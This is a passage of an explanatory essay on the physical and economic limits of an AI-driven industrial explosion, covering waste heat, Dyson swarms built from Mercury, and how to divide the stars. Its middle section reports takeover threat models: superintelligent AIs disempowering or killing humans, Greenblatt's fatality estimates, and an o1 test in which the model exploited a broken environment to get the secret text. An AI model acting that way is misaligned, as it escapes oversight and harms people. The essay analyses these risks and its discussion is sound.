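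The 15% row is an extrapolation from an industry that uses less than 2% of the world's electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why growth might slow, including the price of energy, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data. They conclude that collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step", and it may be relevant that Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin. But the number of doublings doesn't depend on any of this.

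Growth also could not continue at one doubling a year after the 44th doubling. The next would require a second star like the Sun, and even light takes over four years to reach the nearest other star.

### The Earth overheats first

Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, and the Earth has to become warmer to radiate more of it into space. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, gives a formula for the average surface temperature when people add heat from another source, such as nuclear fusion, to the heat from sunlight:

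T = ((S + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

T is in kelvin. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 961 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, and p is the added heat per square metre of the same disc. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10⁻⁸, and the 33 allows for the greenhouse effect. Starting from today's 2×10¹³ watts, the formula gives:

| Doublings of energy use | Average temperature |
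|---|---|
| 0 | 15 °C |
| 7 | 16 °C |
| 9 | 20 °C |
| 10 | 25 °C |
| 11 | 34 °C |
| 12 | 50 °C |
| 13 | 75 °C |

After 11 doublings of energy use, the planet's average temperature would be close to that of the hottest places today. The actual temperature would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which strengthens the greenhouse effect. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the surface would reach the boiling point of water after a little over 14 doublings. But Earth would become unlivable well before then, and before energy use matched incoming sunlight at 13 doublings.

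Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. But the Earth now reflects about 30% of sunlight, and panels that caught all sunlight would absorb that share too. They would have to cover every field and ocean, and by Murphy's formula they would raise the average temperature to 38 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or its own fuels. That much growth is about 14 doublings, which would take only 14 years if energy use doubled every year.

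Shading the Earth could offset some of the heat, but after 12 doublings the shades would have to block two-thirds of the sunlight the planet now absorbs.

A great deal of growth is still possible before this point. In a conversation with Wiblin, Carl Shulman estimates that harvesting 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person, which is around nine doublings from today. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, a million watts could power the equivalent of 50,000 brains for every person alive. Industry that used much more power than this would have to move into space, or it would make the Earth unlivable.

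### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm from Mercury. The swarm would supply the energy to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy, which they calculate would take at most six hours of the Sun's output if the machines each probe had to deliver were small enough.

Mercury is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Machines would mine it, make solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would send power back to the mines, which could then launch more material. The calculation depends on five assumptions:

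- The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of this power goes into launching material, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre.
- Turning the material into working collectors takes five years.

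One square kilometre of collectors catches about 9×10⁹ watts at Mercury's distance, of which 3×10⁸ go into launching. Another square kilometre requires 7.8 million kilograms of rock, and launching it takes 7×10¹³ joules, or less than three days of that power. The slow step is therefore the five years of processing. In that time, each square kilometre can launch the material for about 680 more. If each generation takes five years and is 680 times as large as the one before,

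680⁶ ≈ 10¹⁷

so six generations, or 30 years, would be more than enough for the 4×10¹⁶ square kilometres of a full swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's own, more detailed calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet disappearing in the last four years.

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details aren't very important, and for energy efficiency this is right. If only a thousandth of the power went into launching, instead of a tenth, the rough version would take about 93 years. Slow processing matters more, because the total would be nearly 220 years if processing took 50 years instead of five.

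Heat would also limit how fast Mercury could be dismantled. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman points out that if the Sun's full output became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 K. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and no known material stays solid much above 4,000 K. The blogger generously assumes that launching a load produces only as much waste heat as the energy it uses. Even so, removing the whole planet would take about 50 years at a steady 4,000 K, and 840 years at 2,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg use one-tenth of the power for launching. If the rest all became heat on Mercury, removal would take nine times as long.

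This objection to dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years is convincing, but a swarm might not need the whole planet. Collectors a hundred times lighter would require only 1% of Mercury's mass. Miners could take that from the surface, using a sixtieth of the energy needed to dismantle the planet. At 2,000 K, launching the material would take about 14 years. A partial swarm would need even less. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass, even with collectors as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's. It also warns that a swarm may be hard to maintain, because the collectors would need constant steering to avoid a chain reaction of collisions.

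Other estimates of the construction time vary widely. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a swarm of simple mirrors, with most of the complicated equipment on Mars or near the Earth, and expects construction to take roughly 50 years. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) suggests that it would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. But that paper considers a swarm with the mass of Jupiter, which takes vastly more energy to pull apart than Mercury. It also compares the project with cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took centuries to build with human workers, who can't double their numbers every few years.

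### A million satellites

Companies have begun to plan computing in space, though on a far smaller scale. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), they would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometres above the Earth and exchange data mainly by laser. SpaceX calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all of the Sun's power.

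The FCC's notice opened the application for public comment but did not approve it. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that backs them. The application therefore shows what SpaceX wants permission to do, but commits it to very little.

SpaceX has applied to launch a million satellites, about 59 times the 16,910 that the European Space Agency said were in orbit at the time (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space*, 2026). SpaceX projects that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually, according to Introl (2026), a data-centre contractor. That is nearly twice the average power of all today's data centres, but only 0.5% of the power humanity uses. At that constant rate, matching humanity's present power use would take 200 years.

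Power capacity would have to double 52 times to get from 100 gigawatts to a full Dyson swarm. SpaceX would launch its satellites from Earth, so its plan lacks the feedback loop that makes the Mercury scheme fast. To create that loop, satellites would have to help make more satellites from material already in space.

Nachtrieb and Smith mention that LoneStar Data Holdings also plans to put data centres in space. According to a reader's comment under IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called SpaceX's plan "far from reality".

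### Would anyone build all this?

Production can keep doubling only if someone wants the output. Binder argues that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. This could sustain demand for the first few years, but a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings. Demand for the other 40 or so would have to come from elsewhere, such as rival states, people who want larger minds or longer lives, or altruists who want to create more happy beings.

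Rivalry between countries could keep growth going for longer. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year with full reinvestment. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much after two years. Both may therefore keep building factories they don't otherwise want, because they are afraid of falling behind.

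Binder uses a similar argument against the idea that regulation will stop the explosion. If one country bans automated factories, another can allow them and become far richer. Shulman gives the example of Dubai, which grew quickly by welcoming construction while cities such as San Francisco restricted it. A worldwide ban therefore looks unstable, but a small country that welcomed automated factories would still need chips, machine tools and minerals from other countries, which could refuse to sell them. So regulation might delay growth for a long time even if a few governments opposed it.

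A few tasks that are hard to automate could also delay the whole rebuilding. AI tools have already multiplied the amount of code that some programmers write, but the output of finished software has grown far less. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that is only another 4.3 doublings, and it assumes that people can retrain for whatever work remains. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* raises an earlier problem, which is that AI can't learn from data that don't exist. Robots could collect data about the physical world, but only after somebody had built them.

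Past inventions are another reason for doubt. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without a lasting jump in the rate. Shulman's explanation is that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, so shortages of everything else soon limited the gains from more computing. The older inventions had the same limit, since they all still needed people. The historical record is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about an economy that needs no workers.

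Murphy expects growth in energy use to end within decades or a few centuries, long before waste heat becomes a real problem. His reasons are that fossil fuels powered most past growth and that the human population will stop rising. Solar-powered robots would avoid both limits if people could build them.

Most of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says that they are then predicting that it won't. His tables can't settle this because they assume it will. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise thought that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

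The Mercury scheme is even more speculative. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than estimating when, or whether, anyone could build it. They also think it unlikely that a whole society would devote itself to a single project like this. But in a civilisation that could copy its factories in space, one group with a square kilometre of solar panels and a few decades to itself might be enough.

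## Would Earth be left as it is?

A complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in permanent darkness unless its builders let some light through. People would probably want that light, since they live here. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might not care.

### A gap in the swarm

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that giving up little by sparing Earth is not a reason to spare it. Yudkowsky has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and favours an international treaty to stop its development.

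The price comes from geometry. Sunlight spreads over a sphere, and Earth blocks a small disc of it, so Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4×10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5×10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5×10⁻¹⁰

where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. This is one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. The same share of $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. Similarly, an agent that always wants more would be slightly worse off with a gap in its swarm. Unless it cared about something on Earth, it would get nothing in return. The amount is also large in absolute terms, since the light that reaches Earth carries three million times the power that today's data centres draw.

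The calculation is correct, but it treats the Sun as a point. For the whole Sun to be visible from all of Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 430,000 kilometres in radius, which is wider than the Moon's orbit. One part in 73,000 of the Sun's light would escape through it, or $2.3 million on Arnault's scale. The builders could recover nearly all of this with extra collectors farther out, around the beam that reaches Earth.

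They could also build the whole swarm outside Earth's orbit, but its waste heat could make Earth too hot. If the swarm's inner face were at 300 K and radiated freely, Earth's average temperature would be about 93 °C by Murphy's formula, so they would have to insulate that face. A closed swarm nearer the Sun would pass energy on to Earth as infrared, which might keep the planet at around 5 °C, but plants can't live on infrared.

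Sparing the planet itself would be a bigger sacrifice than sparing its sunlight. Earth has 0.2% of the mass of all the planets, equivalent to $380 million of Arnault's fortune, and half the mass of the four rocky ones. A finished Dyson swarm could take it apart with about a week of the Sun's output. Earth's matter might therefore be well worth having for an agent confined to the solar system, though it would be a tiny fraction of the total for one that could reach billions of galaxies.

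### Trade and land

Perhaps humans could pay for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
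| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs.

The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Suppose trade earns Freedonia $10 a day, but its own machines could earn $100 a day on Sylvania's land. Freedonia would gain by taking the land if conquest cost less than $90 a day. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

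Even without conquest, people may not earn enough from trade to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage guarantees neither a job for everyone who wants one nor a wage above any particular level. People still keep horses for pleasure, but there are far fewer horses than before the car. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

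A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that conquest also has drawbacks. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, which has no army, but would lose more than it gained. An AI that attacked humans would have to overcome their resistance and might alarm other AIs. If it seized human property, it would set a precedent that others could use against it.

Other commenters answer that a superintelligence with advanced enough weapons could kill everyone while losing almost nothing, and that AIs that did all the work could agree to stop supporting humans. Trade and law might therefore protect people for as long as AIs need humans or distrust each other. The need seems unlikely to last, and distrust would protect humans only until the AIs made a deal that left humans out.

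### What the argument is meant to show

Yudkowsky later explained that he meant the argument only to rebut the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. He didn't mean it to prove that AI won't care, which he believes for other reasons. If an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because people need so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth (ignoring the energy lost in growing food).

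Within that scope the argument works, though readers have criticised the comparison with Arnault. One estimated that Arnault has given away about $100 million, but he chose the causes himself, which is Yudkowsky's point. Another said that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, not asking for a gift. That distinction would matter to most people, but not to an agent completely indifferent to humans, because it would give up the same amount of sunlight either way.

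### How much concern would be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two further reasons for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. It could burn living things as fuel, and it might want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

Life on Earth would matter as fuel only early on. It contains roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about 2×10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in under a ten-thousandth of a second. The risk of a rival is more serious for a weak AI, but a commenter replies that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

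The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in the comments on Soares's post that an AI is more likely to spare humans because doing so would take so little. He guesses that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference about humans would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

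Ryan Greenblatt agrees about the price in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The main cost of keeping people alive would be a slower industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A rough calculation shows why this is cheap. Light sent today could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay reduces that distance by one light year. The volume within reach then shrinks by

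3 / (16×10⁹) ≈ 2×10⁻¹⁰

or about four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

Four galaxies is a tiny share but an enormous amount of matter, so whether the AI would wait a year for humanity's sake depends on what kind of concern it has. It would wait if it were willing to give up a billionth of whatever it owned, but not if it thought Earth was worth at most a hundred star systems.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI could have many slightly human-like preferences, most of which wouldn't give humanity even a slightly nice future. For example, an AI that liked something about humans might prefer to replace them with beings that had more of it. Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully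 share human values.

Christiano finds this far too confident, because most minds probably have messy preferences and an AI would have dealt with humans from the start. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at about 85%, while a reader of the same post puts it at 10–15%. Nobody has observed an AI with that much power, so these estimates mostly reflect what people expect such minds to be like.

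#### When a little concern fails

Even an AI that cared slightly might let people die. Greenblatt gives three main ways this could happen:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it much more than the lost galaxies suggest.
- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to it, as people and organisations often fail to do cheap things that they care about only slightly.

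Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay would barely affect the total resources the AIs eventually share, but an AI that delayed could lose most of its share to the others.

Greenblatt gives these failures a combined chance of around 20%, so a small motivation is both present and sufficient with probability

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

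The takeover itself could also kill people, and a few AIs might actively want to. Allowing for everything, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over, and expects about 35% of people to die if it doesn't come to that. The expected share of people who die is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

These estimates are about whether people would survive, which they could do even if Earth didn't stay as it is. An AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks the software copies might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth.

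If almost nothing is at stake, a slight preference for turning Earth into a giant data centre, or for improving it, could be as decisive as a slight preference for leaving it alone. Earth in its current form is therefore less likely to survive an AI takeover than humanity is.

### An AI with limited wants

An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would have no reason to take the two-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky replies that companies wouldn't stop at building such an AI. They want systems that can cure cancer, and training on hard problems rewards persistence.

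The post's example is from 2024, when OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a computer program. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found another fault that let it start a fresh copy of the program, and had the copy print the secret text the model was trying to steal. Yudkowsky expects that if a company did build an easygoing superintelligence, that company or a competitor would then build a more profitable one. An easygoing AI might also save itself effort by building a helper that was not easygoing.

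But a system can perform well without always seeking more. A commenter points out that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, often gave up points once it was sure to win, because its designers had trained it to win regardless of margin. Programs trained to maximise their margin reportedly play much more aggressively.

However, few real-world outcomes are as certain as a won game of Go. If an AI wants only to keep one factory running, and each doubling of the factory's defences halves the risk of losing it, another doubling will always help at least a little. Limited wants would protect Earth only if the AI also ignored very small risks and every other AI able to build a swarm were equally easy to satisfy.

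### What would other powers think?

A superintelligence might one day meet aliens, or AIs built by aliens. One commenter argues that it would then be better off if it hadn't destroyed its creators for a trivial gain, because they might take the destruction as a sign that it breaks its promises.

Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting such a power, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the power would hold Earth's destruction against it, and this would cost it 1% of its resources. The expected loss is

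0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸

or 50 times the cost of a year's delay.

The numbers are invented. Another commenter compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which says that you should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. Just as another god might punish believers, another power might dislike humans, or think that an AI that spares them is easy to exploit. The argument works only if there is some reason to expect more powers that want humans alive than powers that don't. An AI might also satisfy the powers that value humans by keeping only a record of them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but that wouldn't protect Earth.

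*Epistle to the successor*, addressed to a future AI, suggests a simpler motive. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and may later discover a use for life on Earth. Destroying the biosphere and then restoring it might take more resources than keeping it, and the restored humans would have less reason to trust the AI. This is a good reason to wait, but it becomes weaker as the AI learns more, especially if it can store everything it wants to know about Earth.

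### If people are still in charge

Most people would need a strong reason to give up Earth. They live on it, it has the only life anyone has found, and leaving it its sunlight would use only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of today's world economy is about $45,000 a year. Waste heat would also push heavy industry off the planet long before anyone finished a Dyson swarm. A civilisation that people still controlled would therefore probably keep Earth, though not necessarily unchanged.

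The other planets are a harder case, since nobody lives there. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist view that people have duties to planets and moons themselves and should keep them as free as possible from Earth's influence, including robots. Its supporters cite the Antarctic Treaty and the US Wilderness Act as evidence that such protection is feasible, and they want to act while humans have barely touched these places. But the Antarctic Treaty protects a continent where it is hard to make a living, whereas Mercury would be extremely valuable for building a Dyson swarm.

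#### Seven-eighths wilderness

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials for as long as its economy grows exponentially. They argue from prudence, without assuming that rocks have rights. People are bad at noticing exponential growth until it is nearly too late. When they have used an eighth of a resource, most of it is left, but three more doublings of their total use will exhaust it.

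Elvis and Milligan illustrate this with iron. They estimate that an eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. (Without the four largest asteroids, which they suggest setting aside, it is about 600,000 times.) If iron use grows by 3.5% a year, roughly its rate since the early industrial revolution, it doubles every 20 years. Twenty doublings multiply it by about a million, so humanity would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years and would then have 60 years to stop growing.

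More distant supplies wouldn't help for long. By their count, the icy bodies of the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune would add about 60 years, and the far more distant Oort cloud of comets another 80. The masses they give actually imply about 220 extra years in total, not 140, but the conclusion is the same.

The proposal is less strict than it sounds. It doesn't cover the Sun's material, and might not cover Jupiter's, which would be very hard to extract. Wilderness doesn't have to be untouched, and scientists could still visit. People also wouldn't have to preserve seven-eighths of every object, because they could use more of one and less of another. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass among the asteroids, and might count each tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, as two.

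The rule is flexible enough that it might even permit a Dyson swarm built from Mercury. Mercury has about 3% of the combined mass of the four rocky planets and 6% of their surface area, so builders could use the whole planet and stay under one-eighth on either measure. Elvis and Milligan say that unique places may need stronger protection, but the one-eighth limit wouldn't give it to Mercury or Earth.

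The rule also depends on slow growth. If humanity reached the limit after the same 20 doublings, faster growth would leave much less time to react:

| Doubling time | Time until one-eighth is used | Time left before everything is used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 400 years | 60 years |
| 2 years | 40 years | 6 years |
| 1 year | 20 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 20 months | 3 months |

A limit of one-eighth of the materials is sensible for an economy that grows like today's. In an industrial explosion that doubled production every year, the limit would have to be 2⁻⁶⁰ of the materials, or about a billionth of a billionth, to give 60 years' warning. After a capability jump, people would need to agree before the growth began on when to stop.

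#### The cost of leaving things alone

The opposing view is that unused matter and energy are wasted. The sunlight that reaches Earth could supply today's average power to more than 70 trillion people, nearly 9,000 times the present population. On a linear view, an untouched Earth is therefore a loss, however beautiful it is.

On the same view, a civilisation that left seven-eighths of every star system unused could achieve at most about an eighth of the possible value, if matter is the limit on value. On a bounded view, it might lose almost nothing. But Elvis and Milligan's proposal covers only our solar system, and about 10²² are within reach. Even on a linear view, leaving ours entirely unused would give up only about one part in 10²² of the total, if people ever settle the rest. If they never leave the solar system, they could lose most of what they might have achieved by following the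 proposal.

Elvis and Milligan also leave open what people may do with the other seven-eighths once growth has stopped. People could still use Earth's rock later if they left it alone now, but they could not restore Earth exactly after taking it apart. Unused sunlight is gone for good, but Earth receives very little of the Sun's light. If people left Earth its sunlight for a thousand years while they decided what to do with the planet, they would forgo about as much energy as the Sun emits in 14 seconds.

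## Who should decide what new resources are for, and when?

If people left Mercury alone for a thousand years while they decided what to do with it, they would lose very little of what it could eventually provide. The same is true of the other uninhabited planets and the stars if everybody waits, but someone who didn't wait might take them first and keep them for good.

### Why early claims may last

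Star systems may be much harder to lose than fortunes and empires on Earth, which eventually fall to wars, wasteful heirs or stronger rivals. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that even a moderately developed system can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to cross interstellar space and capture it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the first owners could therefore keep their star systems indefinitely. They might sell some or give them away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill therefore includes space settlement among the events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects.

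This relies on a guess about weapons nobody has built. Hanson allows that someone might be able to destroy a distant system even if they lacked the resources to capture it.

Inside the solar system, early claims could last because a country or company that took most of the Sun's energy output could outgrow all the others without using force. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers".

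### What a race rewards

If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, people have a reason to hurry. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out where this could lead. Settlers land at a star, build up an industry and launch "seeds", craft that can start colonies at other stars. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, and each colony can behave as it likes. Ignoring the time needed to stop, a line of settlers advances at

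speed = distance per trip / (time at each star + travel time)

Suppose every trip covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. One group spends 50 years at each star building launchers. Another spends 100 years because it also wants each place to be good to live in. The first group advances at 14% of the speed of light and the second at 8%. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the second group could reach a fifth as many stars in the same time, even if the first group never got in its way. After many generations, the settlers at the front are descended from whoever hurried most, regardless of what the founders wanted.

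Settlers at the front would also lose nearly all their seeds. Hanson finds that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. Settlers would therefore benefit from protecting their seeds. If a seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing its trip, halving the risk per light year raises that chance to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises it to one in a thousand.

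Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in the race would use up whatever supports fast growth, wasting some of it, and ignore anything that yields returns slowly, which may include most of a star's light.

How bad this would be is uncertain. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether settlers could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to help them go faster. Selection also needs many generations. According to *Space races*, Hanson's settlers go through many because they make short trips, while probes sent straight to distant galaxies go through few. If a trip takes two billion years, another 50 years of preparation hardly changes the average speed.

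Patient settlers could also compete by racing as fast as anyone until they had claimed everything within reach, and only then starting to use it well. The instructions for this strategy would take up very little room in a probe that already carries the designs for a whole industry. Even if the extra instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. The strategy works because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, so the race eventually ends. But the settlers would still use up resources in racing, and their values would have to survive billions of years of copying.

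In 2008, Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions about such a future would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

### Ways to divide the stars

People could agree on some other rule before anyone leaves. What a rule does to the quality of use depends on who ends up with the resources. Suppose there are 100 galaxies and 100 people. An altruist would create one unit of value with each galaxy. A collector would leave every galaxy empty and create none. The other 98 people would each create 0.1 per galaxy. If value simply adds up, as on a linear view, the totals are:

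| Rule | Total value |
|---|---|
| First come, first served, and the altruist is fastest | 100, less whatever the race used up |
| First come, first served, and the collector is fastest | 0 |
| In proportion to wealth (altruist 1%, collector 50%, the rest 49%) | 5.9 |
| Equal shares that nobody may sell | 10.8 |
| Equal shares, and the 98 sell to the altruist | 99 |
| Equal shares, and the 98 sell to the collector | 1 |

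The numbers are invented, but they show that a ban on sales prevents both the best outcome and some of the worst ones.

#### Existing wealth

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything will go to the people who are richest when machines take over all work, or to their heirs. In the past, the inequality caused by the rich saving more partly corrected itself. A worker can use only so many tools, so extra capital earned less and raised the wages of the people who worked with it. Robots that need no workers would remove this correction.

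Among the rich, those who saved most would pull ahead. Suppose capital returns 70% a year, and one owner reinvests 90% of the return while another reinvests half. Their fortunes grow at rates of 0.63 and 0.35, so after 20 years the first is

e^((0.63 − 0.35) × 20) ≈ 270

times as rich as the second, if they started equal. They wouldn't start equal, either. On a scale where 0 means that everyone owns the same and 1 means that one person owns everything, American wealth scores 0.75 and ownership of public shares well over 0.9.

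Like Hanson's race, this way of choosing how to use the stars rewards people for accumulating, not for having good plans, though it also rewards patience. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly. Such a trust might be the altruist in the table, though it might also keep saving forever.

They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would require countries to cooperate because investors can move their money. If capital returns 100% a year and an investor puts all new capital into the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other within a year. Investors might also avoid the tax by moving capital to outer space, which is outside every country's jurisdiction. A tax on natural resources would avoid this problem, because owners can't move land or a star. Natural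 resources account for no more than about 5% of the world's income today, so such a tax couldn't raise much yet. But their share would presumably approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories filled the available space.

#### Equal shares that people can sell

The epilogue of the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario starts more equally. It gives each person a claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies, and lets people sell their claims. The scenario also sets aside a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically, and bans slavery and torture everywhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the galaxies out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too weird.

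Sales would allow the kind of trade described earlier, in which people content with a comfortable life near home leave the distant galaxies to the few who want to fill them with good lives.

But buyers need money, so sales would bring back much of the existing inequality. The critic who argued that having more galaxies would mean longer lives compares the design to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled most of the industry. If people expect the same to happen with galaxies, the critic adds, they will try to get as rich as possible before the capability jump, and may oppose safety measures that delay their gains.

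Other readers doubt that many people would sell. World wealth is roughly $60,000 per person, so if everyone sold two galaxies, today's buyers could pay at most about $30,000 for each, even by spending everything they had. A few people might refuse to sell for religious reasons or because they would like to own a galaxy. If prices were very low, a later government might also declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

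A reader also objected that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious or political fanatics. A ban on torture would prevent some of the worst uses but wouldn't make the others good. According to the scenario's supplement on space, even defining the ban precisely might take advanced AI a lot of thought.

#### Equal shares that nobody can sell

The same critic proposes making the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Most countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. Inalienable shares would prevent any buyer from acquiring the whole universe and protect people from selling their own future cheaply.

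It would also leave resources with owners who have no use for them. In the table, the altruist could do ten times as much good with each galaxy as its owner, but the owner couldn't sell it even if both wanted to trade. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home. That works for nearby stars, but the expansion of space would prevent anything from coming back from most galaxies.

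Any equal division also needs a rule for who counts as a person. If newcomers get nothing, the people alive on the day of the division will own the universe forever. If every new person gets a share, whoever has the most descendants gets the most, and a digital mind could gain more shares by copying itself every day. The critic suggests counting all the copies of one mind as a single owner.

#### Release in stages

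Everyone could instead divide a small part of the resources now and leave the rest for later. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions releasing 10% at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. The critic would start with everything within 1,000 light years and allocate each further 1,000-light-year shell later, through some contest or civic process.

The region within a thousand light years contains roughly ten million of the some 10²² stars within reach, so deciding how to use it would leave nearly everything undecided. Expanding by a thousand light years at a time would take about 16 million rounds to cover the reachable universe, so the later steps would have to be much larger.

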